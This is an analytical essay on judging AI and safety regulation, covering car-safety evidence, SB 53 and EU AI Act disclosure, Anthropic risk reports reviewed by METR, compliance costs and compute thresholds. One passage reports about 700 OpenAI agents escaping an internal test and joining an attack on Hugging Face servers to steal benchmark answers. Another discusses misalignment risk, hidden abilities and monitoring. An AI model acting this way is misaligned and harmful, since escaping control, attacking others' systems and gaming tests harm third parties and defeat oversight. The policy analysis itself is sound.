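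It is plausible that drivers take more risks in safer cars, but the evidence has gone against the claim that this cancels the whole gain. The epidemiologist Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and other vehicles the standards did not cover. He later compared cars built before and after the standards that were on the road at the same time, and estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. New and old cars may have had different kinds of drivers, so that figure is also uncertain.

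Seat belt laws provided a better test because American states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence of more careless driving.

The government's road safety agency calculated in 2015 that safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. That figure is too high for regulation alone, because it includes features that carmakers added voluntarily. It also takes the number of crashes as given, so it would miss any extra crashes caused by people driving less carefully in safer cars. But saving even a small fraction of those lives would be a large benefit.

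Car safety standards also favour incumbents, because a small manufacturer spreads the cost of design and crash tests over fewer cars, but the standards still saved many lives.

### Catastrophes with no outcome data

These methods need many accidents to count. There has not been an AI-assisted pandemic, so nobody can compare the number before and after a law. An assessor can instead go back to the chain of steps written out for each provision and ask for evidence for each step.

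A law that requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon prevents harm only if three conditions hold. First, developers have to run tests they would otherwise have skipped. Internal records from before and after the law would be evidence of that. Second, the tests have to find dangerous abilities, and the developers then have to block them. Outside experts can check this by trying to get past the safeguards. Third, blocking those abilities has to prevent harm that would otherwise occur. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from another model, even a perfect safeguard on the first one prevents very little harm.

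The expected harm that a rule prevents in a year is then:

**probability of the harm × its size × share of cases covered × rate of compliance × effectiveness of the duty**

The probability is the chance of harm without the rule. Effectiveness is the proportion by which the duty reduces the risk when a covered company complies. All the numbers below are invented.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
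|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Size of the harm | $300 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | 10 |
| Share of cases covered | 60% | 80% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Rate of compliance | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Effectiveness of the duty | 1% | 10% | 30% | 30 |

The middle values give $1 trillion × 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or $56 million a year. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the last column shows how much each one can change the result. The probability matters most here, since raising it from its low value to its high one increases the result from $5.6 million to $560 million. Effectiveness comes next, and better information about coverage or compliance would make little difference.

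People who disagree about the probability can still use the formula. If this rule cost $20 million a year, it would be worth having whenever the yearly probability was above about 1 in 2,800. When an assessor compares two rules aimed at the same catastrophe, its probability and size cancel out. The choice then depends mostly on effectiveness, which researchers can study.

However, multiplying average compliance by average effectiveness can overstate how much a rule reduces risk. Suppose two developers pose equal risk. The careful one complies fully but was already doing what the law requires, so the rule has no effect on it. The careless one complies 20% of the time, and the rule halves its risk when it does. Average compliance is 60% and average effectiveness is 25%, which gives a 15% reduction in risk. The actual reduction is 5%, because the rule only lowers the careless developer's risk,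 and that developer rarely complies.

Car safety rules had a similar problem. They required seat belts in every new car, but in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore them.

### Whether disclosure laws have changed AI developers' conduct

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises its duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if one is. It must review the framework every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a model, and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

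Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or in some other way. Signatories to the code must keep a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office every update. The underlying obligations have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the AI Office spent the first year on support and technical discussions with developers, so it is too early to judge what enforcement will do.

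Twelve developers had published frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul, so the baseline for both laws already included them. The laws therefore add less than a list of their duties suggests. Their main contribution should be to stop companies from dropping or quietly weakening their promises.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether companies disclose material changes when they revise their frameworks. Zhu collected every available public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if, for example, it altered a threshold or turned "must" into "may". For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn about the change. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure.

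Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. It dropped the number in the revised text, but described the levels as "sharpened" in the announcement. Some weakening may be sensible, since a company can discover that a test it promised is useless, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about.

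Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. This raw comparison covers three revisions before the law and five after, with no unaffected group, and Zhu claims no causal effect. No second person coded the changes independently, and the language models that checked the coding often disagreed about what counted as a vague mention. The data still give no sign that the law made revisions easier to follow. Zhu also found no published explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. The state has reason to ask xAI about this, but the missing explanation doesn't prove a breach, because SB 53 doesn't define a material change.

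The law did change what companies write. In December 2025 Anthropic produced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on updates closely follows SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode calls the framework weaker than Anthropic's main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right. A law that makes voluntary commitments binding may also shrink them, because a company has a reason to promise less once a state can fine it for breaking the promise.

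SB 53's requirement to report incidents within 15 days had its first big test in the summer of 2026. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal test and joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had chosen to admit. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. During drafting, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

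In the formula's terms, the reporting duty lost most of its value at the coverage stage, at least in this case. There is some evidence that SB 53 has changed documents, but no good evidence yet that it has changed how developers test or protect models.

### From a published report to assurance

A disclosure law could still work indirectly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public comparisons of frameworks can show lagging companies what is feasible and which gaps to close. But readers also need *assurance*, meaning good reason to believe that what a company publishes is true.

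In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to mid-July. The report contains far more than SB 53 requires a company to publish. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low, up from very low in February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument for this rating into eight numbered claims, including that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that its monitoring would probably stop most of the harm.

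In October, METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

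The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. Good safeguards may also protect people from the next model, but protection that comes from the current model's limited ability could disappear with the next one.

The reviewers also saw Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of that evidence would have been too optimistic. The review was "relatively lightweight" because it relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

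METR had reached a similar result before. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not establish this rating, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

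Publishing did reveal one serious failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap had ended four months before the report appeared, so publication can't have closed it, but a company that knows it will have to publish may look harder for such gaps.

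SB 53 requires no outside review. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate its risks if nobody checks, but argues that it has little incentive to, because its reports leave a written record that others could later use against it. That argument is reasonable for outright lies but less convincing for the problems METR found, which were weak arguments and missing evidence. The law also exempts false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. The summaries on internal use are confidential, so few people could compare them with later events.

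Outside review is limited when the company controls what reviewers may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers that the redactions affected them. Readers know that a competent outsider looked, but they have to take its word for what it saw. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence could check it without giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

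## Estimating the burden on competitors and new entrants

An assessor also has to estimate how far a rule holds back competitors and keeps new firms out of a market. The usual explanation of how this happens comes from research on monopoly. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can hurt its competitors. It can sell below cost, but it then loses the most because it sells the most. It can also raise its competitors' costs, which makes them produce less. The dominant firm can then raise its price or win customers immediately, so it gains even if no competitor closes.

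A mandatory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Salop and Scheffman also cite an American mining case in which an industry-wide wage deal raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large mechanised ones.

The strategy doesn't always pay. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small ones follow it. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when:

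**rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ rise in dominant firm's average cost > 1 + demand elasticity ÷ (small firms' market share × their supply elasticity)**

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. An elasticity is the percentage change in sales or output when the price changes by 1%. Suppose small firms have 40% of the market, the demand elasticity is 1 and the small firms' supply elasticity is 2. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1 ÷ 0.8, or 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit would raise the price by $4, so the dominant firm profits if the rule costs it less than $4 a unit. If the demand elasticity is only 0.1, meaning customers hardly react to price, the price rises by $8. A dominant firm therefore has the most to gain from costly rules when its customers have few alternatives.

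### How safety rules raise costs

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the original theory of raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that grow with output. Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. For example, a developer has to write one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't raise the cost of serving the next customer, so it doesn't directly affect the price. It reduces the number of firms, because some leave the market and others never start.

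Delay can also burden new entrants more than established developers. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a month and has to wait six months for approval of its first model. It will spend $6 million before it can sell anything, while an established developer can keep selling its existing model.

Companies that help to write a standard can also gain an advantage, because they know what it will require and can steer it towards what they already do. A new Chinese chatbot company, for instance, has to meet a testing standard that Baidu, DeepSeek and other competitors helped to write.

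The burden of officials' discretion over approvals is harder to estimate, because a company can't budget for a decision it can't predict. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls this "a de facto licensing regime" and argues that Congress should write a proper framework. Anthropic had other models to sell in the meantime, but a start-up with a single model would have lost its whole business.

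### What a fixed cost means for firms of different sizes

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% |

The smallest firm in the table pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. If the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, no covered firm pays more than 1%. However, a firm with a 10% profit margin would lose a tenth of its profit when it grew just past $500 million, so it has some reason to stay below the threshold.

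Revenue is a poor basis for judging the burden on a start-up that has not sold anything yet. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) instead compared compliance costs with the total investment needed to build each model. Training a frontier model already cost around $100 million in 2024, which *Certified Safe* (2024) calls prohibitive for most firms. A requirement that costs $5 million to meet would add only 5% to that, but a far larger percentage to the costs of companies that train smaller models or adapt someone else's.

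### Published estimates

The $5 million figure is invented, so an assessor should replace it with real estimates where they exist. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates for the EU's AI Act, one by Laurer and colleagues and one by Koh and colleagues.

Other cost estimates come from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) took the official estimate for a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have required developers of powerful models to report to the government, and asked three chatbots to estimate the same cost. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) did something similar with four chatbots for AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives a cost figure for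 California's rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laurer and colleagues (2021) | EU AI Act | Up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system |
| Koh and colleagues (2024) | EU AI Act | Up to €400,000 for some types of system |
| US Commerce Department | Reporting rule for powerful models | 333 hours in the first year |
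| ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, for Rinehart | The same reporting rule | 280, 380 and 1,140 hours in the first year |
| Four chatbots, for Rinehart | California's AB 1018 | $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years |
| Crenshaw | California's privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules | Nearly $16,000 a year per small business |

Most of these are far below $5 million a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reporting rule would cost between $56,000 and $228,000 in its first year, which is less than 0.5% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in annual revenue. AB 1018 would cost such a firm at most 1.2% of its revenue a year. The exception is the 17% figure, an upper limit from 2021, before European legislators added duties for general-purpose models.

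None of these estimates is very reliable. Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs, but ChatGPT's estimate for the reporting rule was lower than the official one, and Claude's was four times as high as ChatGPT's. A chatbot's guess also can't replace a record of hours worked. The Chamber of Commerce campaigns against the rules whose costs it estimates. No figure in the table covers a licence or an outside evaluation of a frontier model, which would probably cost much more than a report. The best evidence would come from companies that have complied with SB 53, if they published what they spent.

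The number of firms a law covers can matter more than the cost per firm. According to Rinehart, California's water board warned that AB 1018's definitions might cover Excel workbooks. If the law applied to businesses that use them, even a modest cost to each could easily add up to more than a handful of AI developers would pay under a much stricter law.

### Evidence from data protection law

Data protection laws provide better evidence because they have applied to large and small firms for years. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018.

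The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the market became 17% more concentrated on a standard index. Google and Facebook gained the most market share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

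Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Because the law affected apps all over the world, the study mostly compares the periods before and after it, and other changes to the store may explain part of the drop. Some of the lost apps may also have been careless with people's data, and the law was meant to remove those. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since the missing apps would include good ones.

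Jia and colleagues compared venture capital investment in young companies in the EU with that in the United States and the rest of the world. After the GDPR, the EU had 31% fewer deals a month in ventures that rely on data and 18% fewer in ventures that sell to consumers. This comparison overstates the loss if some investors moved their money from Europe to America, because each deal that moves lowers the EU's count and raises America's.

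*The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024), the source of those figures, applies the same approach to China. The Cybersecurity Law, which passed in November 2016 and took effect in June 2017, sets rules for personal data and network security and requires some companies to store data inside China. The paper compares the monthly number of deals in China with the number in nearly 70 other countries from November 2015 to June 2018, controlling for income, interest rates, unemployment and each country's own trend.

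In the internet and software industries, which the law targets, deals fell by 8 to 36% after it passed and by 11 to 18% after it took effect, depending on the version of the calculation. Early-stage deals fell more than later ones, which suggests that new firms bore much of the burden. The effect on other industries was small.

The timing is a weakness because Chinese venture investment began to slow unusually sharply in March 2016, eight months before the law passed. The study argues that a general slowdown should have hit every industry, whereas the internet and software share of Chinese deals was steady until the law passed and then dropped. This is reasonable, but only one country had the law, so anything else that happened to Chinese internet companies in those months would look like an effect of it. The study also stops in June 2018 to avoid the trade war with the United States, which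 leaves only a year of data after the law took effect.

Foreign investors cut back on deals, but Chinese investors didn't. This pattern fits a law whose main motive was national security and whose rules on where data may go are hardest on foreign companies. A law that only protected users' privacy would probably have deterred fewer foreign investors, so part of the burden seems to come from the national security aim.

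Both laws apply to companies of almost any size, so they are useful as a warning about broad AI rules but are weak evidence about rules for the largest developers. Rules that cover only the largest companies can still affect start-ups indirectly, because those companies fund and buy start-ups. The main question about China's antitrust guidelines for internet platforms is whether they have this effect.

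### Deciding which developers to cover

One way to protect entrants is to limit a rule to companies that can afford to comply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this argument about requiring developers to present a structured case, with evidence, that a model is safe. If the requirement covers only a few well-resourced developers, they can absorb the cost, and the regulator can review their work quickly and properly.

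Lawmakers usually decide which AI models a law covers by setting a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California and the EU have set different thresholds.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| **Revenue threshold** | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | None |
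| **Lighter duties** | Developers above the compute line with less revenue report incidents and publish basic facts about new models | All providers of general-purpose models document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data |
| **Models below the compute line** | Not covered | The Commission can add them one by one |

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for models above the EU's training compute threshold, which include assessing and reducing risks and reporting incidents. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its provider may contest this. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which matters for safety. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained with about a tenth of the threshold compute, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic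 Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it. SB 53 gives regulators no such power, so it would not cover a small but dangerous biology model.

SB 53's revenue test protects entrants better, but a well-funded company with little revenue could train a frontier model and still avoid the law's heaviest duties. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

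### Why a fixed threshold catches more firms each year

Developers use more computing power every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how fast investment grows and how many companies train large models.

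| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI has counted 33 public models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might be. Only two of the 33 were above 10^26. The list stops in mid-2025, so it understates the number today. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

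The 33 models came from only 12 developers, though, and a company with six covered models doesn't need a separate legal department for each. But the 12 included start-ups such as Mistral and Inflection, whose models were close to the threshold. Outsiders can't tell with confidence which side of the threshold such models are on, because Epoch's compute estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute it knew.

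Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also getting cheaper. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That implies something like $10 million for 10^25 FLOP. If so, the hypothetical $5 million duty would raise the training costs of a company that only just crossed the threshold by about 50%.

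In October 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, objected to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

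Sacks is right that the compute threshold is too low for a frontier rule. By mid-2025 the largest known training run had already used about 46 times as much. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, at least for now, since most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a large one. It could become true if lawmakers counted the original model's compute toward the threshold for every company that adapts it. Raising the threshold each year or adding a revenue test would fix much of the problem while keeping the rule.

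The EU has found it hard to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision. Industrial and safety aims thus led to the same request, but by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

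### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that changing the threshold for which models are regulated won't be enough. They propose regulating large AI developers regardless of which models they make, identifying them, for example, by their annual spending on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

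They mainly argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which it trained to reason through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch thinks o1-mini was probably below the EU's lower threshold as well.

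Training compute is also hard to define. Developers use one model to produce training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute for that data counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether to count both the lost work and the work that replaces it. A company might also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then build a powerful successor below the compute threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the answer that exempted them. Regulators would then have to audit training runs, with little gain in safety.

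A rule for developers can also address risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider. It spares new entrants its burden from the start, because it doesn't cover companies that spend little.

Under the proposal, a small company could build or adapt a dangerous model without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of regulation still have a role, and they limit their proposal to the most advanced general systems, so a specialised model like ESM3 would need separate treatment. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI spending, which can be as technical as counting FLOP. SB 53 is already partly a rule of this kind, since its revenue test applies to the company, though its compute test applies to the model.

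### When the burden is worth paying

Some of the burden on entrants is necessary for safety. A biological weapon made with a start-up's help would kill as many people as one made with Google's, so exempting start-ups can leave the hazard in place. Whether a duty should cover a small developer depends on how much of the danger that developer accounts for.

Suppose a duty costs each developer $5 million a year and prevents $56 million of expected harm a year across all developers, reducing each one's risk by the same proportion. The duty is worth imposing on a developer that accounts for more than about 9% of the risk. A start-up with 1% of the risk would pay $5 million to prevent $560,000 of harm, and might also leave the market, which would reduce competition. An equally effective test that cost $200,000 would be worth requiring even from the start-up. This is a reason to give small developers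 cheaper duties, while keeping a power to designate the unusual ones that are dangerous for stricter duties.

A burden is avoidable if officials could remove it with little or no loss of protection. Common examples are separate reports to several states about the same model, slow approvals with no deadline, a standard that only one company's method can satisfy, and a threshold that nobody updates. Governments can also pay for shared tests so that each start-up doesn't have to build its own. The European Commission has backed extending the AI Act's simplified duties for small firms to somewhat larger ones. This is sensible as long as the simpler paperwork contains nearly as much information, since leaving out what regulators need to know would reduce safety.

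A safety rule can even help entrants. Salop and Scheffman note that if a measure raises demand, that gain has to be weighed against the higher costs. A hospital may be reluctant to buy from an AI company it has never heard of, and a credible outside test could reassure it. An established company needs the test less because customers already know its name.

Firms that never start are the hardest to count, but an assessor can estimate the effect on them by comparing the number of new companies and early-stage deals in covered and uncovered markets, as the studies of China and the GDPR did. Another sign of burden is developers clustering just below a threshold. If many stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or held their revenue at $490 million, the duties above the threshold would be costing them more than the official estimates suggest.

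## Reaching a verdict when motives are mixed

By this stage an assessor has evidence about a provision's purpose and estimates of the harm it prevents and the burden it puts on competitors. These can conflict, because a provision may protect people well even though officials adopted it partly to hurt a rival or a critic. The verdict then depends on how much motive should count, a question with three serious answers.

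### Only effects matter

On the first view, motives don't matter when judging a regulation. A ban on a poisonous food additive saves the same number of children whether its author cares about children or owns shares in a substitute. Repealing the ban because its author stood to profit would put children at risk again.

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) supports this view, although Scanlon does not think that only consequences matter. He thinks an act is permissible if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. As Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon separates whether someone may do something from whether they decided to do it in the right way. A Mafia boss who usually eats for free might pay for one meal just to show off. He shows the restaurant owner no respect, but he owes only the money, so paying is permissible. Similarly,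 a legislator who votes for a good safety law to please a donor deserves criticism, but the law does not.

Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. If someone breaks a promise to hurt you, you have reason to worry about what they will do next. Someone who fakes concern for a rich relative to gain an inheritance also does wrong, by misleading the relative. A government that presents a trade barrier as a health rule similarly misleads voters.

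Lillehammer objects that an intention can be part of what makes an act wrong. If an official who is entitled to ask for your papers does so only to enjoy the power, you can reasonably think the request wrong partly for that reason. Scanlon could reply that the real wrong is the harm or the control over you. But a victim who has grown used to a bully and no longer feels hurt can still object to the bullying.

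Lillehammer also questions one of Scanlon's main arguments, that permissibility applies only to things we can choose and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. Someone who finds two aims equally reasonable can surely choose between them. The argument seems even weaker for a legislature, which debates its purposes and often writes one into the law.

### Motive as a forecast

The second view starts from Scanlon's point that a motive can be evidence of effects that have not happened yet. A government that adopted a data-security rule to discipline one company, for example, will probably inspect that company first and most strictly.

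The forecast has to cover everyone who will enforce the rule, and they may not be the people who wrote it. Congress probably passed the TikTok law for security reasons, but a president with other aims decided whether to enforce it. Officials with good motives can also enforce a rule unevenly because they are short of staff.

As a working rule, motive matters more when a regulation gives its enforcers more discretion. Even a spiteful regulator could do little to abuse a requirement that new cars have rear-view cameras, because a car either has one or it doesn't. But if a rule lets officials block any online service that "endangers public order", its effect depends almost entirely on who the officials are and what they want.

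A rule can leave little discretion and still be bad. The text of Texas's truck limits discriminated against trucks that competed with the railway, so estimating the limits' effects would reveal the harm without any inquiry into motive.

The working rule can be put as a calculation:

**expected value = chance of fair application × value if fair + chance of selective application × value if selective**

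Suppose a rule is worth +100 compared with having no rule if officials apply it as written, and −40 if they apply it selectively. The units could be millions of dollars a year, after subtracting costs. The rule breaks even when the chance that officials apply it as written is 40 ÷ (100 + 40), or 29%. If an amendment limits what officials can do with the rule, so that selective application is worth −10 instead of −40, the break-even chance falls to 10 ÷ (100 + 10), or 9%.

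| Chance of fair application | Original rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +72 | +78 |
| 50% | +30 | +45 |
| 20% | −12 | +12 |

Motive matters more when the gap in value between fair and selective application is larger. For the original rule the gap is 140, so evidence of a bad motive that lowers the chance of fair application from 80% to 50% reduces the expected value by 42. If selective application were worth +95, the gap would be 5, and the same evidence would reduce the expected value by only 1.5, which an assessor could nearly ignore.

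An assessor can estimate the chance by checking for signs of a hidden purpose, such as exemptions and skipped procedures, and by looking at the agency's record with similar powers. A range is often enough. For example, people who put the chance anywhere between 40% and 70% can agree that the original rule is better than nothing.

The loss from misuse is usually the weakest input, because the governments most likely to misuse a rule may also do the most damage with it. If a hostile government could increase the loss from 40 to 200, the break-even chance would rise to 67%. An assessor should therefore estimate the loss under a plausible bad enforcer as well as the current one.

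### Motives that wrong people

The third view is that some motives make a rule wrong even if it protects people. Anderson and Pildes give the fullest defence in *Expressive Theories of Law*, where they argue that a person suffers an *expressive harm* when others treat her according to a principle that expresses the wrong attitude towards her. For example, a neighbour who throws beer bottles onto your lawn shows contempt for you, in addition to leaving you the same mess as if the wind had blown them there.

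They apply this to governments without claiming to know what legislators think. A law that denies black people the vote expresses contempt even if every legislator privately feels none and is only pandering to white voters. The test is the law's public meaning, which people can work out from its wording, its history and the practices around it.

A 1975 Supreme Court case about Richmond, Virginia, is a clear legal example of judging a policy's purpose separately from its effect. The city was 52% black in 1970, before an annexation reduced the share to 42%. It later divided its council into nine wards, four of them with large black majorities. The Court held that this gave black voters fair representation, so the annexation had no unlawful effect. But it sent the case back for a lower court to examine the purpose, because an annexation meant to discriminate would have "no legitimacy at all".

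Anderson and Pildes extend the argument to commerce between American states. States may pass inefficient laws that burden outsiders, as Maryland did when it barred oil producers from owning petrol stations. They agree with the legal scholar Donald Regan that courts mainly strike down laws meant to help a state's own businesses at the expense of those in other states. Such laws treat people in other states as opponents instead of partners in one union. The North Carolina apple case fits this account only loosely, because the Court ruled against the state without finding a protectionist motive.

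The legal scholar Matthew Adler doubted that what a law expresses has moral weight of its own, and asked what would be wrong with an official endorsement of religion that had no effect on anyone. Anderson and Pildes answered that it would still be wrong. Adler later said that he had been criticising theories about the *linguistic* meaning of laws, and agreed that the two sides had "failed to join issue". Their exchange therefore leaves open whether what a law expresses matters morally in itself.

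A more practical objection is that this view could lead to deaths. Anderson and Pildes reply that respecting people includes caring about what happens to them, so consequences still matter. But they deny that anyone can add expressive and ordinary harms on one scale. Their view therefore limits what a government may do, and no number of lives saved would remove the wrong.

That sounds harsher than it usually is, because a government can often adopt the same protection again for a proper reason. The Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that set aside school time for "meditation or voluntary prayer" because its purpose was to encourage prayer, but the Court accepted that a neutral law could provide a period of silence. If letting a safety duty lapse would be dangerous, officials could keep it in force while they redo it, as American courts sometimes allow for defective regulations. The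 new version may be better documented but still have the same improper aim, which is a reason to check how officials enforce it.

The limit also covers fewer motives than it might seem to. DuPont wanted to sell substitutes for CFCs, which insulted nobody. Silencing critics is different, because it denies them the standing of citizens who may disagree with the government. The Pentagon may drop an AI supplier that won't meet its terms, but it wrongs the supplier if it drops it to punish public criticism, even if the military ends up with a more dependable system. Protectionism falls between the two. A state that shelters its own growers treats outsiders unfairly, but the harm is mostly economic, so an estimate of the effects will usually include it.

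An assessor can apply all three views in order. A provision that would not exist without a motive such as silencing critics should not stand in that form. For every other provision, the assessor estimates the effects and uses motive to judge how officials will apply it. The question of improper motive can arise again years later, when officials enforce the law. *Expressive Enforcement* argues that much of a law's message depends on how officials enforce it, so they can wrong critics with a law that had a decent purpose when it passed.

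### Comparing with what is achievable

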